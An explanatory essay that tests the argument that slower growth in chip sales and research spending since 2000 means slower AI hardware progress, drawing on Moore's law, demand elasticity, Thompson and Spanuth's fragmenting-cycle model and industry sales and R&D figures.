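# Does slower growth in chip sales and research spending since 2000 mean slower hardware progress for AI?

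## What is the argument, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Computer chips, or semiconductors, do the arithmetic in phones, cars and data centres. Artificial intelligence (AI) needs an unusual amount of it. Developers train a large AI model by running many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. For several decades chips improved very quickly. Better chips increased the industry's sales, which paid for research that improved chips further. Around 2000, growth in both sales and research spending fell sharply. Some people infer that AI hardware must improve more slowly as well.

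Spelled out, the inference has four claims:

1. After 2000, chip sales and spending on chip research grew more slowly than before.
2. Chips keep improving at a steady rate only if the research behind them keeps growing.
3. So the hardware that developers use for AI improves more slowly than it otherwise would.
4. So training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model, grows more slowly too.

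Any of these claims could be false even if the others were true. Sales growth may have recovered, since the AI boom that began in 2023 has brought chip companies a lot of money. Chips may keep improving at the old rate even if research spending stays large but stops growing. AI chips may improve faster than other chips, because designers can build them around one narrow kind of arithmetic. Even if chips stopped improving, AI companies could increase training compute by buying more of them.

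A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Sarah Constantin's essay *The Transistor Cliff*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, also argues that slower chip progress means slower AI progress. It bases this on physics and cost, not research budgets: transistors are close to the smallest size that works, and memory cannot feed data to processors fast enough. So evidence that chip progress has slowed does not by itself show that a shortage of money was the cause. The cause matters for forecasting because spending could rise again, which would not remove a physical limit.

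### Chips and the firms that make them

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors, often billions, wired together into circuits. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) groups chips by whether they calculate (processors), store information (memory chips), or connect the computation to the physical world.

The semiconductor industry sold nearly a trillion chips in 2023 for $527 billion, according to *2024 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2024), by the American trade association SIA. The average selling price, which is chip revenue divided by the number of chips sold, was therefore a little over fifty cents. AI chips are among the most expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus supercomputer at about $7 billion for 200,000 AI chips, or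 about $35,000 per chip including the equipment around it.

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, which means multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the main examples. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the accelerator and can supply it with data quickly.

Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as 90 nm or 3 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The names once matched the size of a transistor, according to the essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*. They are now just labels, and a 3 nm chip need not have any feature three nanometres long.

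Few firms handle every stage of chipmaking. Designers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm own no chip factories. Foundries manufacture other firms' designs. The largest foundry, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which has a large share of the world's chip factories, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes. Intel, Samsung and memory makers such as Micron both design and manufacture chips. Equipment makers such as ASML and Applied Materials sell factory machines, and Cadence sells chip design software. Market analysts at theCUBE Research divide the industry roughly this way.

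All of these firms do research, so "research spending" has to cover chips, manufacturing processes and equipment. Nobody has an exact total. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a starting figure of $100 billion a year worldwide. It extrapolates this figure from Intel's budget and allows for it to be ten times higher or lower.

Even an accurate figure for research spending does not measure how much research is done. If a company's research budget rises by 5% and its engineers' pay also rises by 5%, the company gets no more research. Economists therefore calculate research effort by dividing spending by the wage of skilled researchers. Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of research effort. Research intensity is the share of sales that firms spend on research, so it can rise while research spending falls, if sales fall faster.

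### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, for a ten-year forecast. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) recounts his reasoning. Putting more components on a chip makes better use of the manufacturing process, so the cost per component falls until too many chips come out faulty, and then it rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a certain number of components. Moore saw that this number had been doubling every year and predicted that it would keep doubling for another decade, from about 60 to about 60,000. In 1975 he forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years, which is the version people now quote.

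Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest cost per transistor doubles about every two years. People often leave out the part about cost, though Moore himself said the law "is really about economics". Including it affects whether the law still holds. Constantin reports that the number of transistors per chip kept to its schedule, but the cost of each one stopped falling in 2011.

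Under Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, a transistor whose dimensions and voltage shrink by 30% takes up half the area, draws half the power and switches about 40% faster. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many of these faster transistors without running hotter. This worked until the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage without letting current leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. Constantin says that clock speeds, the rate at which processors step through their work, have been flat since 2004. New process nodes still give designers more transistors, but hardly faster ones. This matters less for AI than for many other uses, because a neural network's arithmetic splits easily into pieces that can run at the same time.

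Neither rule measures what an AI developer gets for a given budget. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, complained that it was unclear exactly what Moore's law stated, and proposed restating it as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Computing power per dollar is usually called price-performance, meaning the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Here, hardware progress means only improvement in price-performance.

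Hardware progress for AI comes from both smaller transistors and specialised design, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes between the two. For example, some accelerators can work with shorter, less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well, and this alone has raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten. So hardware progress for AI could continue at the same pace even if Moore's law slowed down, at least for as long as designers kept finding such improvements.

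### Where training compute comes from

Training compute matters because models get better with more of it. Constantin cites a relationship that OpenAI found in 2020, in which ten times the compute lowers a language model's prediction error by about 11%. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. Four quantities determine how many a training run performs:

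training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × running time × utilisation

Hardware spending is the cost of the chips and the machines around them. Multiplying it by price-performance gives the number of operations per second that the system can perform at full speed, and multiplying that by running time gives the total it could perform over the whole run. Utilisation is the share of full speed that the system reaches, which Constantin puts at 30 to 75%. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

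Colossus, for example, has a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, according to Pilz and colleagues. It cost $7 billion, so each dollar bought about 29 billion FLOP per second. Running the whole machine for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation would yield about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The four quantities multiply together, so their yearly growth factors do too. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the peak performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Price-performance therefore improved by roughly 30% a year (2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.3). If hardware progress had been half as fast, at 15% a year, and cost had grown at the same rate, performance would still have grown about 2.2-fold a year (1.9 × 1.15). With no hardware progress, it would have grown 1.9-fold.

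Pilz and colleagues also split the 2.5-fold growth into 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times the performance per chip. Performance per chip therefore grew 60% a year, but price-performance grew more slowly because the cost per chip was also rising. For example, a chip that does twice the work for twice the price has the same price-performance as the chip it replaces.

The step from slower hardware progress to slower growth in training compute is weakest where it leaves out spending. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) puts growth in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. That is faster than hardware efficiency improved, and the report attributes the growth mainly to higher spending. But spending cannot multiply every year for ever, and once it levels off, growth will depend more on hardware progress. Forecasters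 therefore estimate each factor separately. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of a well-known forecast of AI timelines, gives yearly multiples for willingness to spend, the price of a FLOP and the length of training runs.

### Slower growth is still growth

Industry statistics usually give growth as a compound annual rate, the constant yearly percentage that would take a quantity from its first value to its last. According to Electronic Design's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing*, chip sales grew at a compound rate of 12.0% a year from 1978 to 2018, and research spending grew at 14.5%. Over forty years, this small difference in rates has a large effect, since the first multiplies a quantity by 93 and the second by 225. A single rate for the whole period does not show changes in growth within it, so these two figures cannot show whether growth slowed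 around 2000.

The argument starts from slower growth in chip sales and research spending, which people easily mistake for a decline. Sales double in about six years at 12% annual growth and in about fourteen at 5%. An industry that slows from 12% to 5% still sells more every year, and if it keeps putting the same share of sales into research, its research budget also doubles in about fourteen years. Electronic Design reports that research spending rose by only 1% in both 2015 and 2016, yet the $64.6 billion that firms spent in 2018 was a record.

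The chip industry's research spending kept growing after 2000, but more slowly than before. If a given amount of research produces a given rate of improvement, slower growth in spending should not have slowed chip progress at all. The argument therefore depends on each further improvement taking more research than the last, so that spending has to keep growing just to maintain the same rate of progress.

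### Who made the argument

The argument has no obvious author. Its earliest ancestor seems to be a note in Bostrom's 1997 essay, which estimated when computers would match the processing power of a human brain by extending Moore's law. In the note, he put microchip research at $20 to $30 billion a year and added that progress could slow "if funding begins to level out, as it sooner or later will". The essay therefore linked research funding, chip progress and the arrival of AI. But Bostrom was writing before the slowdown, about what could happen if funding levelled out, and he did not ask where the funding came from.

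The other parts of the argument appear in separate sources. Industry analysts supply the figures on chip sales and research spending. The economist Kenneth Flamm describes chip innovation as a self-reinforcing process and finds that gains in processor performance fell sharply after 2000, but he draws no conclusion about AI. The AI forecaster Katja Grace (2017) noted that price-performance "tentatively looks slower than usual". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) bases its sceptical forecast partly on chip progress slower than Moore's law, but not on the chip industry's sales or research budgets.

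Two writers came closer to this argument. One was the blogger Peter McCluskey, who argued in *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) that computing gets cheaper as chip shipments grow, because manufacturers cut costs with practice. This links market size to hardware progress and then to AI, but through manufacturing experience, leaving out research. McCluskey also reached the opposite conclusion. He expected shipments of AI hardware to grow about 15% a year, as processor shipments had, so that costs would keep falling roughly tenfold per decade.

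Rakesh Kumar (2023) came closest to making the whole argument. In a June 2023 *Fortune* article, Kumar blamed weak investment and consolidation among chip companies for smaller gains in computing power, just when generative AI needed larger ones. A few weeks earlier, an optimistic forecast from Nvidia had led investors to rush into AI stocks.

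## How did chip sales pay for better chips, and how can that cycle break?

Kumar's argument that weak investment explains smaller gains in computing power can hold only if chip companies' revenue affects how fast chips improve. For decades it did, through a loop called the virtuous cycle. Research let manufacturers fit more transistors onto the same area of silicon, so each transistor cost less. Cheaper transistors made new products worth building. Customers then bought so many more transistors that revenue rose even though prices fell, and chip companies spent part of that revenue on research for the next process node. The cycle can break at any of these steps.

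### From a cheaper transistor to the next node

Gordon Moore compared the chip business to selling land. In 2006 he wrote that finished silicon had sold for about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the industry, with memory a little cheaper and microprocessors about twice as expensive. Walden Rhines, who ran the chip design software company Mentor Graphics, kept records for 25 years and also found that revenue per unit of silicon area stayed roughly constant (*Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law*, 2019). If the price of a given area of silicon stays the same while the number of transistors on it doubles, each transistor costs half as much.

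Denser chips are good for customers but risky for the industry. When density doubles, customers can get the same number of transistors from half the silicon. If they wanted no more transistors, the industry would lose half its revenue, so successful research would leave less money for further research.

New uses prevented this, and chip companies learned early to create them by cutting prices. Moore (2003), in *No exponential is forever*, attributed the industry's growth to its technology and to "an extremely elastic market". Moore recalled that the first integrated circuits were hard to sell, partly because customers could not test the transistors inside them. His colleague Robert Noyce offered a circuit for less than the separate parts would cost, and less than their company, Fairchild, was spending to make it. Moore concluded that "whenever you have a problem, you lower the price."

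Cheaper chips create new uses only if the products that contain them get cheaper or better too. Using cost estimates for individual factories and products, Igami (2025) found that technical change lowered production costs and that the resulting cuts in wholesale prices reached the markets for finished goods.

In the last step of the cycle, higher sales raise research budgets, as long as firms keep spending the same share of revenue on research. According to Rhines, that share was about 14% for more than thirty years.

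Sales also lower costs without any research spending, because manufacturers improve with practice, an effect McCluskey's forecast relied on. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 makers of memory chips over seven product generations, from 1974 to 1992. Each time the total number of chips made in a generation doubled, the cost per chip fell by about 20%, largely because fewer chips were faulty. But they found only weak statistical evidence that experience with one generation helped with the next, and only in two of the seven generations.

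### Why demand must be elastic

Suppose a company sells 100 chips at $10 each and then halves the price. It has to sell more than 200 chips to take in more than the original $1,000. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is always ε, halving the price changes revenue as follows:

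new revenue = old revenue × 2^(ε − 1)

When the price of chips halves, revenue stays the same if the price elasticity of demand is 1, rises by 74% if it is 1.8 and falls by 29% if it is 0.5. If a fixed share of revenue goes to research, the research budget changes by the same percentage. Price cuts can therefore fund more research only if the elasticity is above 1.

The published estimates that Irwin and Klenow collected for chips range from 1.5 to 2.3, but several of them cover a single type of chip over a few years. When one type gets cheaper, some of its new buyers would otherwise have bought another type, so their purchases add little to the industry's total sales.

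Moore's figures for the whole industry imply a smaller response to falling prices. Moore said that over 35 years, annual revenue grew 80-fold, or about 14% a year, while the number of transistors shipped each year grew 300-million-fold. The average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar. If falling prices caused all of the growth in purchases, the elasticity was about 1.3, and each halving of the price raised revenue by about 22%.

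Sales later responded even less to falling prices. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *How Semiconductors Save Consumers Money* (2016), the price of a transistor fell by 36% a year from 1996 to 2015, about as fast as over Moore's 35 years. But Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) reports that chip sales grew by only about 5% a year from 1996 to 2016. For this period, the same calculation gives an elasticity of about 1.1, which means that halving the price raised revenue by only about 8%.

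These numbers suggest that the cycle weakened partly because customers responded less to cheaper transistors, and not only because engineers found transistors harder to improve. But the calculation is crude, because economic growth and inflation also raise sales, and inflation was higher in Moore's period. The mix of chips also changed, and Rhines notes that memory, especially flash storage, came to account for most of the transistors sold. Memory transistors are very cheap, so the average transistor price can fall faster than the price in any particular kind of chip.

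### What expensive factories require of sales

A new process node needs research and new factories, and the factories need large markets to recover their cost. In 2017 a factory for the next node cost about $7 billion, according to the industry estimate that Thompson and Spanuth use. Spread over five years, that is $1.4 billion a year before wages and materials. A factory that makes 10 million chips a year has to recover $140 on each of them, while one that makes 100 million has to recover only $14.

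Over 25 years the cost of a leading-edge factory rose by 11% a year. The combined cost of the factory and developing its manufacturing process rose by 13% a year from 2001 to 2014. If sales grow by 5% a year while these costs grow by 13%, the cost per dollar of sales doubles in a little over nine years. Moore noticed in 2006 that capital costs were rising faster than revenue. He thought companies had to keep up with new processes anyway, because a firm with an older process gets fewer transistors from the same expensive silicon.

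Many companies dropped out instead. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 manufacturers with a leading-edge factory in 2002–2003 and four in 2014–2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then decided not to develop the next node. If the companies had divided the market equally, each survivor's share would have grown by about 14% a year. The market itself grew by 5% a year, so each survivor's sales would have grown faster than costs, which rose by 13% a year. But a company can gain market share only until it has the whole market. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if the trends continued, the market would support just one leading-edge manufacturer by some time between 2026 and 2032. They instead expected that manufacturers would have to release new nodes more slowly before then.

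According to Thompson and Spanuth's 2018 working paper, Intel began in 2016 to move to a new node every three years instead of every two, which gave it more time to recover the cost of each one. Intel also planned to raise its average selling prices. With both changes, what customers get per dollar improves less.

Still, newer factories also produce more, so the price of a factory is a poor guide to the cost of a transistor. Rhines found that equipment costs per transistor fell about as fast as revenue per transistor, by more than 30% a year. So the industry kept spending roughly the same share of its revenue on equipment, but for fewer, larger manufacturers. Rising factory costs limit how many companies can compete, and they do so well before they stop chips from improving.

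### Why so many industries used the same chips

The easiest way to find a large enough market is to sell the same chip to many industries. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) developed the standard theory of how this works. A general purpose technology is one that many industries use and that has a lot of room for improvement. Improving it also makes those industries' own research more productive. For example, better chips make it worthwhile to develop better medical scanners, and better scanners increase the demand for chips. Steam engines and electric motors played a similar role in earlier periods.

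The theory also explains why such a technology may improve too slowly. A chip company that develops a better chip earns only part of the benefit, since scanner makers and hospitals get the rest. A scanner maker helps pay for chips that will also benefit car makers and banks, but it has no reason to count their gains when it decides how much to invest. Both therefore invest less than would be best for everyone together. So when a group of customers stops buying the shared technology, less money goes into improving it for the customers who remain.

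### Thompson and Spanuth's fragmenting cycle

Thompson and Spanuth argue that this is happening to computers. The shared technology in their account is the universal processor, or CPU, which can run any program. A specialised processor does fewer things better. For example, a typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but performs about 100 times as many calculations in parallel.

While CPUs were improving quickly, few customers had a reason to switch to specialised chips. A specialised chip costs more because fewer buyers share the design cost, and a new CPU might match its performance within a few years. When CPUs improve slowly, the specialised chip keeps its advantage for longer.

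Their model compares two ways to spend the same money. A user can buy one specialised chip, whose performance stays constant, or a series of CPUs, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does more total work over the period. If CPUs improve by a fraction λ each year and the period lasts T years, the specialised chip must start out faster than the CPU by at least this factor:

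required speed-up = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

The period T is the time for which the price of one specialised chip would keep the user supplied with CPUs. It depends on N, the number of specialised chips sold, because a larger N spreads the design cost more thinly. Thompson and Spanuth assume that users replace a CPU every four years, that either chip costs $50 to make, that a CPU carries another $50 of fixed costs, and that the specialised design costs $30 million in total. This gives:

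T = 2 × (1 + 30,000,000 / (50 × N))

The values of λ come from US Bureau of Labor Statistics price data, in which CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The table shows how many specialised chips had to be sold for a design to break even.

| Speed-up over a CPU | CPUs improving 48% a year | CPUs improving 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
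| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

In 2000–2004, a specialised chip with a market of about 83,000 units was worth designing only if it was 100 times as fast as a CPU. In 2008–2013, it needed to be only twice as fast.

The exact numbers are not very reliable, partly because they depend heavily on the 8% figure. At 29% a year, the rate for 2004–2008, the formula requires sales of about 410,000 chips for a twofold speed-up, instead of 81,000. In the model, users also keep specialised chips for a very long time. With 83,000 sold, each chip costs about four times as much as a CPU, so T is about 16 years, and with 15,000 sold, T is 82 years. A user whose work can be split up, as a neural network's arithmetic can, could instead spend the money on four CPUs at once. The specialised chip would then need to be only a little more than four times as fast as one CPU, however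 quickly CPUs were improving. The direction of the result is still believable, because a company can keep selling a specialised design for longer when CPUs improve slowly.

The need to rewrite software makes it harder to switch from CPUs to other kinds of chips, or back. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. Users who have paid to move off CPUs are unlikely to return to them soon.

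The CPU market shrinks when customers leave, and also when those who stay see less reason to upgrade. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years, up from every four. Slower sales make the next improvement harder to finance, and as improvement slows, more customers leave. Thompson and Spanuth call this reversal of the virtuous cycle a fragmenting cycle.

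They expect it to divide computing into a fast lane and a slow lane. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is in the fast lane because it gains a lot from specialised chips and has many users. Databases are in the slow lane despite their huge market, because their work is hard to predict and to run in parallel. For example, a bank that processes two $100 withdrawals from a $125 account at the same moment may approve both. Climate modellers could gain from specialised chips but are too few to pay for them. Other groups have enough users but cannot easily pool their orders, although cloud companies can help by buying or designing chips and renting them out.

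### Can specialised chips pay for their own progress?

The fragmenting cycle is bad for CPUs but much less clearly bad for AI, which has a large enough market to support its own chips. The Colossus supercomputer alone contains 200,000 AI chips. That is more than the 167,000 needed to justify a specialised chip with a tenfold speed-up, even when CPUs were improving by 48% a year. AI chips also sell for many thousands of dollars each, so the cost of designing them is easier to recover. Thompson and Spanuth think deep learning would probably have moved to specialised chips even if CPUs had kept improving rapidly.

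A customer who switches to specialised chips does not necessarily take money away from the research that all chips share. TSMC can earn money from a new process node whether it makes CPUs or AI accelerators with it. The switch hurts that research mainly if specialised chips use older nodes. Thompson and Spanuth claimed in 2018 that they often do, but phones suggest otherwise. They reported that universal processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip, and many of the experts they interviewed doubted that it would pay to go beyond 7 nm. Two years later, Apple was selling iPhones with 5 nm chips. Nvidia's main AI chips have also used the newest node or one close to it. So at the high end, specialisation has divided chip design much more than it has divided manufacturing.

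The two kinds of processor can share a chip. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* notes that Thompson and Spanuth omit this possibility, and cites Nvidia's Volta GPUs, which contain special circuits for deep learning but also run ordinary scientific simulations. GPUs already had a large market in computer games before AI developers adopted them, so those developers did not have to pay for their first chips alone.

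A cycle based on AI still needs elastic demand, and the evidence for that is thin. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above 1, based on what customers of two services paid to use language models. If that held in the long run, cheaper AI would bring in hardly any extra revenue. But a short-run estimate leaves out products that people have not built yet, and new products created much of the extra demand in Moore's market.

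More recent data show fast growth in AI use, but its cause is unclear. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the average request from a coding agent, an AI program that writes software, grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. The paper's estimates of the effect of price alone on request size were inconclusive, some positive and some negative. Customers did give more complex work to more capable models, so they may be responding more to what AI can newly do than to its price. If so, better chips could raise sales by making better models possible, even with an elasticity near 1.

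An AI cycle would also depend on fewer kinds of customers than the old one. When PC sales slowed, phone makers were still buying advanced chips. If spending on AI levelled off, a chip designed only for neural networks would have no other large market to pay for its successor.

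## How far did growth in chip sales and research spending fall?

World chip sales grew by about 16% a year from 1980 to 2000 and by only 4% a year from 2000 to 2020. Growth in research spending fell about as sharply, from roughly 20% a year to about 5%. The slowdown probably began around 1995, and its size depends a lot on which years one compares. Sales and research spending both grew faster again in the early 2020s, and AI accounts for most of the recent growth in sales.

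### Chip sales from 1980 to 2025

Most figures for chip sales come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies founded in 1986. Its 49 members report their sales every month, according to SIA (2024), which publishes the totals. Voronoi's *Global Industry Sales of Semiconductors* reposts the yearly figures from 1980, when sales were $9.8 billion, to 2022. The table uses these figures up to 2020 and takes the 2025 total from WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B*. The last column is adjusted for inflation using US consumer prices.

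| Period | Sales in the last year ($ billion) | Growth per year | Growth per year after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1985 | 22.0 | 17.6% | 11.4% |
| 1985–1990 | 50.0 | 17.8% | 13.3% |
| 1990–1995 | 140.7 | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| 1995–2000 | 201.1 | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| 2000–2005 | 225.5 | 2.3% | −0.2% |
| 2005–2010 | 295.3 | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 2010–2015 | 337.3 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 2015–2020 | 436.8 | 5.3% | 3.5% |
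| 2020–2025 | 795.6 | 12.7% | 7.9% |

After adjusting for inflation, growth in chip sales fell from 12.1% a year in 1980–2000 to 1.9% a year in 2000–2020. Lower inflation therefore explains only about two of the twelve percentage points by which growth fell before the adjustment. In constant dollars, annual sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2006.

The recovery after 2020 came mostly from AI chips. Gartner (2026) estimates that AI chips, including the accompanying memory and networking chips, made up nearly a third of sales in 2025, which leaves about $530 billion for all other chips. The whole industry sold $439 billion in 2020, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 6.5% to $439 billion in 2020*, so sales of other chips have grown by about 4% a year since then. The true rate is a little higher because some of the chips sold in 2020 were also for AI. Even so, the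 rest of the industry is still growing at roughly the slow pace of the previous two decades.

Some published averages are higher than the rates in the table. Connector Supplier's *Semiconductors Drive the Electronics Industry* gives 22.2% a year for 1980–1990, 16.9% for 1990–2000 and 5.5% for 2000–2010. These seem to be simple averages of the yearly percentage changes, which overstate growth when sales swing up and down. For example, if sales fall by 50% and then double, they end where they started, but the average of the two changes is +25%. Applying both methods to the WSTS figures gives:

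| Period | Connector Supplier's average | Simple average of yearly changes | Compound annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 17.7% |
| 1990–2000 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.9% |

Even the compound rate for the 1980s is doubtful. Recorded sales in Japan jumped from $0.5 billion in 1983 to $7.4 billion in 1984, probably because the statistics began to cover more of the Japanese market. Excluding Japan, sales grew by about 12.5% a year in the 1980s. But two industry executives gave higher long-run rates. Helms, in *Semiconductor Technology Research, Development, & Manufacturing*, put growth at 17% a year in the 1970s and 1980s. Stork, in *Economies of CMOS Scaling*, put it at 16% a year from 1970 to 1995. In the WSTS figures, sales grew by 14.0% a year from 1984, after the jump, to 2000. That is still more than three times the rate of the next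 twenty years.

Other organisations count sales differently from WSTS, but the differences matter little over long periods. For 2000, Bekker (2001), in *Dataquest*, reported a preliminary total of $222.1 billion, about 10% above the WSTS figure. A 10% error at one end changes the annual growth rate over twenty years by only half a percentage point. The differences matter more over a single year. Gartner and WSTS nearly agree on sales in 2025, at $793 billion and $796 billion, but Gartner (2025) counted $656 billion for 2024, while SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026) gives $630.5 billion. Sales therefore grew by 21% in 2025 by Gartner's count and by 26% by WSTS's.

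### How much the start year matters

Comparing growth before and after 2000 exaggerates the slowdown, because 2000 was the peak of a boom, which raises the growth rate measured up to that year and lowers the rate measured from it. Sales rose by 38% in 2000, then fell by 27% in 2001 and again in 2002.

Sales grew by 4.0% a year from 2000 to 2020, but the rate is 5.4% if the period starts in 1999 and 6.6% if it starts in 2002. Every start year from 1994 to 2002 gives a rate between 4.0% and 6.6%. The choice of start year can raise the later growth rate by more than half, but all of these rates are far below the earlier one.

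The growth rate of chip sales depends heavily on the starting year. Helms, who had run Sematech, a research consortium of chip companies, predicted in 2003 that sales would grow by more than 10% a year through the end of the decade. They grew by 9.9% a year between the 2002 slump and 2010, close to his forecast, but by only 3.9% a year between the 2000 peak and 2010.

Measuring growth from one slump to the next gives a fairer comparison. Sales grew by 14.3% a year between the slumps of 1985 and 1998, by 5.2% between those of 1998 and 2009, and by 6.5% between those of 2009 and 2019. Measured this way, growth fell by a little more than half rather than three quarters.

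### Did the slowdown begin in 1995?

Chip sales were $140.7 billion in 1995 and $138.3 billion in 2002. In between they fell, rose sharply in 1999 and 2000, and fell again. So the industry went seven years without lasting growth, most of them before 2001.

People in the industry also dated the change to 1995. Stork, who was chief technology officer of Texas Instruments, put growth at roughly 5 to 10% a year from 1995 to 2004. Dan Hutcheson, who ran the market research firm VLSI Research, wrote that sales had grown by about 6% a year since 1995 (Hutcheson (2005), in *The R&D Crisis*). The WSTS figures show slightly slower growth, 4.6% a year from 1995 to 2004.

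But 1995 was a boom year too, with sales up by 42%, so measuring from 1995 also exaggerates the break. From 1994 to 2000, sales grew by 12.5% a year, which hardly looks like a slowdown. It is better to compare sales in 2000 with the earlier trend. Sales grew by 14.9% a year from 1984 to 1994, and at that rate they would have reached $228 billion in 2000. They reached $201 billion, at the height of a boom, when they should have been above trend. So growth had very likely slowed before 2000, although the yearly swings are too large to show exactly when.

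The earlier date matters for the virtuous cycle because chips were improving unusually quickly in the late 1990s. Kenneth Flamm reported at a symposium, recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), that gains in price-performance had accelerated sharply between 1995 and 1999. Memory prices fell by 60% a year, compared with a historical rate of about 40%. Slower chip progress therefore cannot explain the apparent slowdown in sales growth, which fits better with customers responding less to lower prices.

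### Research spending

Figures for research spending usually come from the market research firm IC Insights, whose annual report TechInsights now publishes. IC Insights found that spending grew by an average of 14.5% a year from 1978 to 2018, but an average over the whole period would hide any slowdown within it. The published summaries do not give total spending for 2000, but they contain enough information to estimate it.

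Chip firms' research spending grew by between 4.5% and 5.7% a year from 2000 to 2018, when it reached $64.6 billion. The range reflects uncertainty about spending in 2000. According to IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing* (2019), research that year was below its long-run average of 14.5% of sales, or at most $29 billion on WSTS sales of $201 billion. In 2001 research fell by 10% but was above 14.5% of that year's much lower sales, so it was at least $21 billion, which puts the 2000 total at $24 billion or more. If sales in 2000 were as high as some other counts suggest, the lower limit on growth falls to about 3.8%.

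The growth rate of research spending before 2000 is less certain. If growth averaged 14.5% a year from 1978 to 2018, spending was only about $290 million in 1978 and grew by 22 to 24% a year from then to 2000. The 1978 figure looks too low, because it is about 5% of the sales that IC Insights' growth rate implies for that year, while Semiconductor Digest, also using IC Insights data, says research was typically 7 to 8% of sales in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If research was 7.5% of sales in 1980, it grew by 19 to 21% a year from then to 2000, or somewhat less if the 1980 sales figure leaves out much of Japan.

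| Period | Growth in research spending per year |
|---|---|
| 1980–2000 | about 20% (estimate) |
| 2000–2018 | 4 to 6% (estimate) |
| 2008–2013 | 3.3% |
| 2013–2018 | 3.6% |
| 2018–2023 | 8.9% |

From 2008 to 2018, research spending grew by only about 2% a year after inflation. IC Insights attributes this slow growth partly to mergers. From 2015, chip companies agreed to more than 90 mergers and acquisitions worth over $250 billion, and the merged companies cut overlapping jobs and research.

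Research spending then recovered faster than IC Insights expected. In 2019 the firm forecast growth of 5.5% a year, which would have brought spending to about $84 billion in 2023, but it reached $98.8 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *TechInsights*. In 2024 the 20 largest chip companies raised their research spending by 17%, to nearly $99 billion, TechSpot reports. Intel spent $16.6 billion of that total and Nvidia $12.5 billion. TrendForce reports that in their latest financial years Nvidia spent $18.5 billion and Intel $13.8 billion. Nvidia has therefore overtaken Intel, and Intel's cuts have offset part of Nvidia's increase.

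Some of the recovery may come from revisions. IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 4% After Hitting Record in 2020* (2021) gives $68.4 billion for 2020. IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022) gives $71.4 billion for 2021 and $80.5 billion for 2022, but both figures seem to be labelled one year late. The same release gives $52.6 billion for the ten largest spenders in 2021, or 65% of the total, which puts that year's total at about $81 billion. If the labels are wrong, IC Insights had raised its 2020 figure from $68.4 billion to $71.4 billion. A similar revision to the 2018 figure would lower the growth rate since then.

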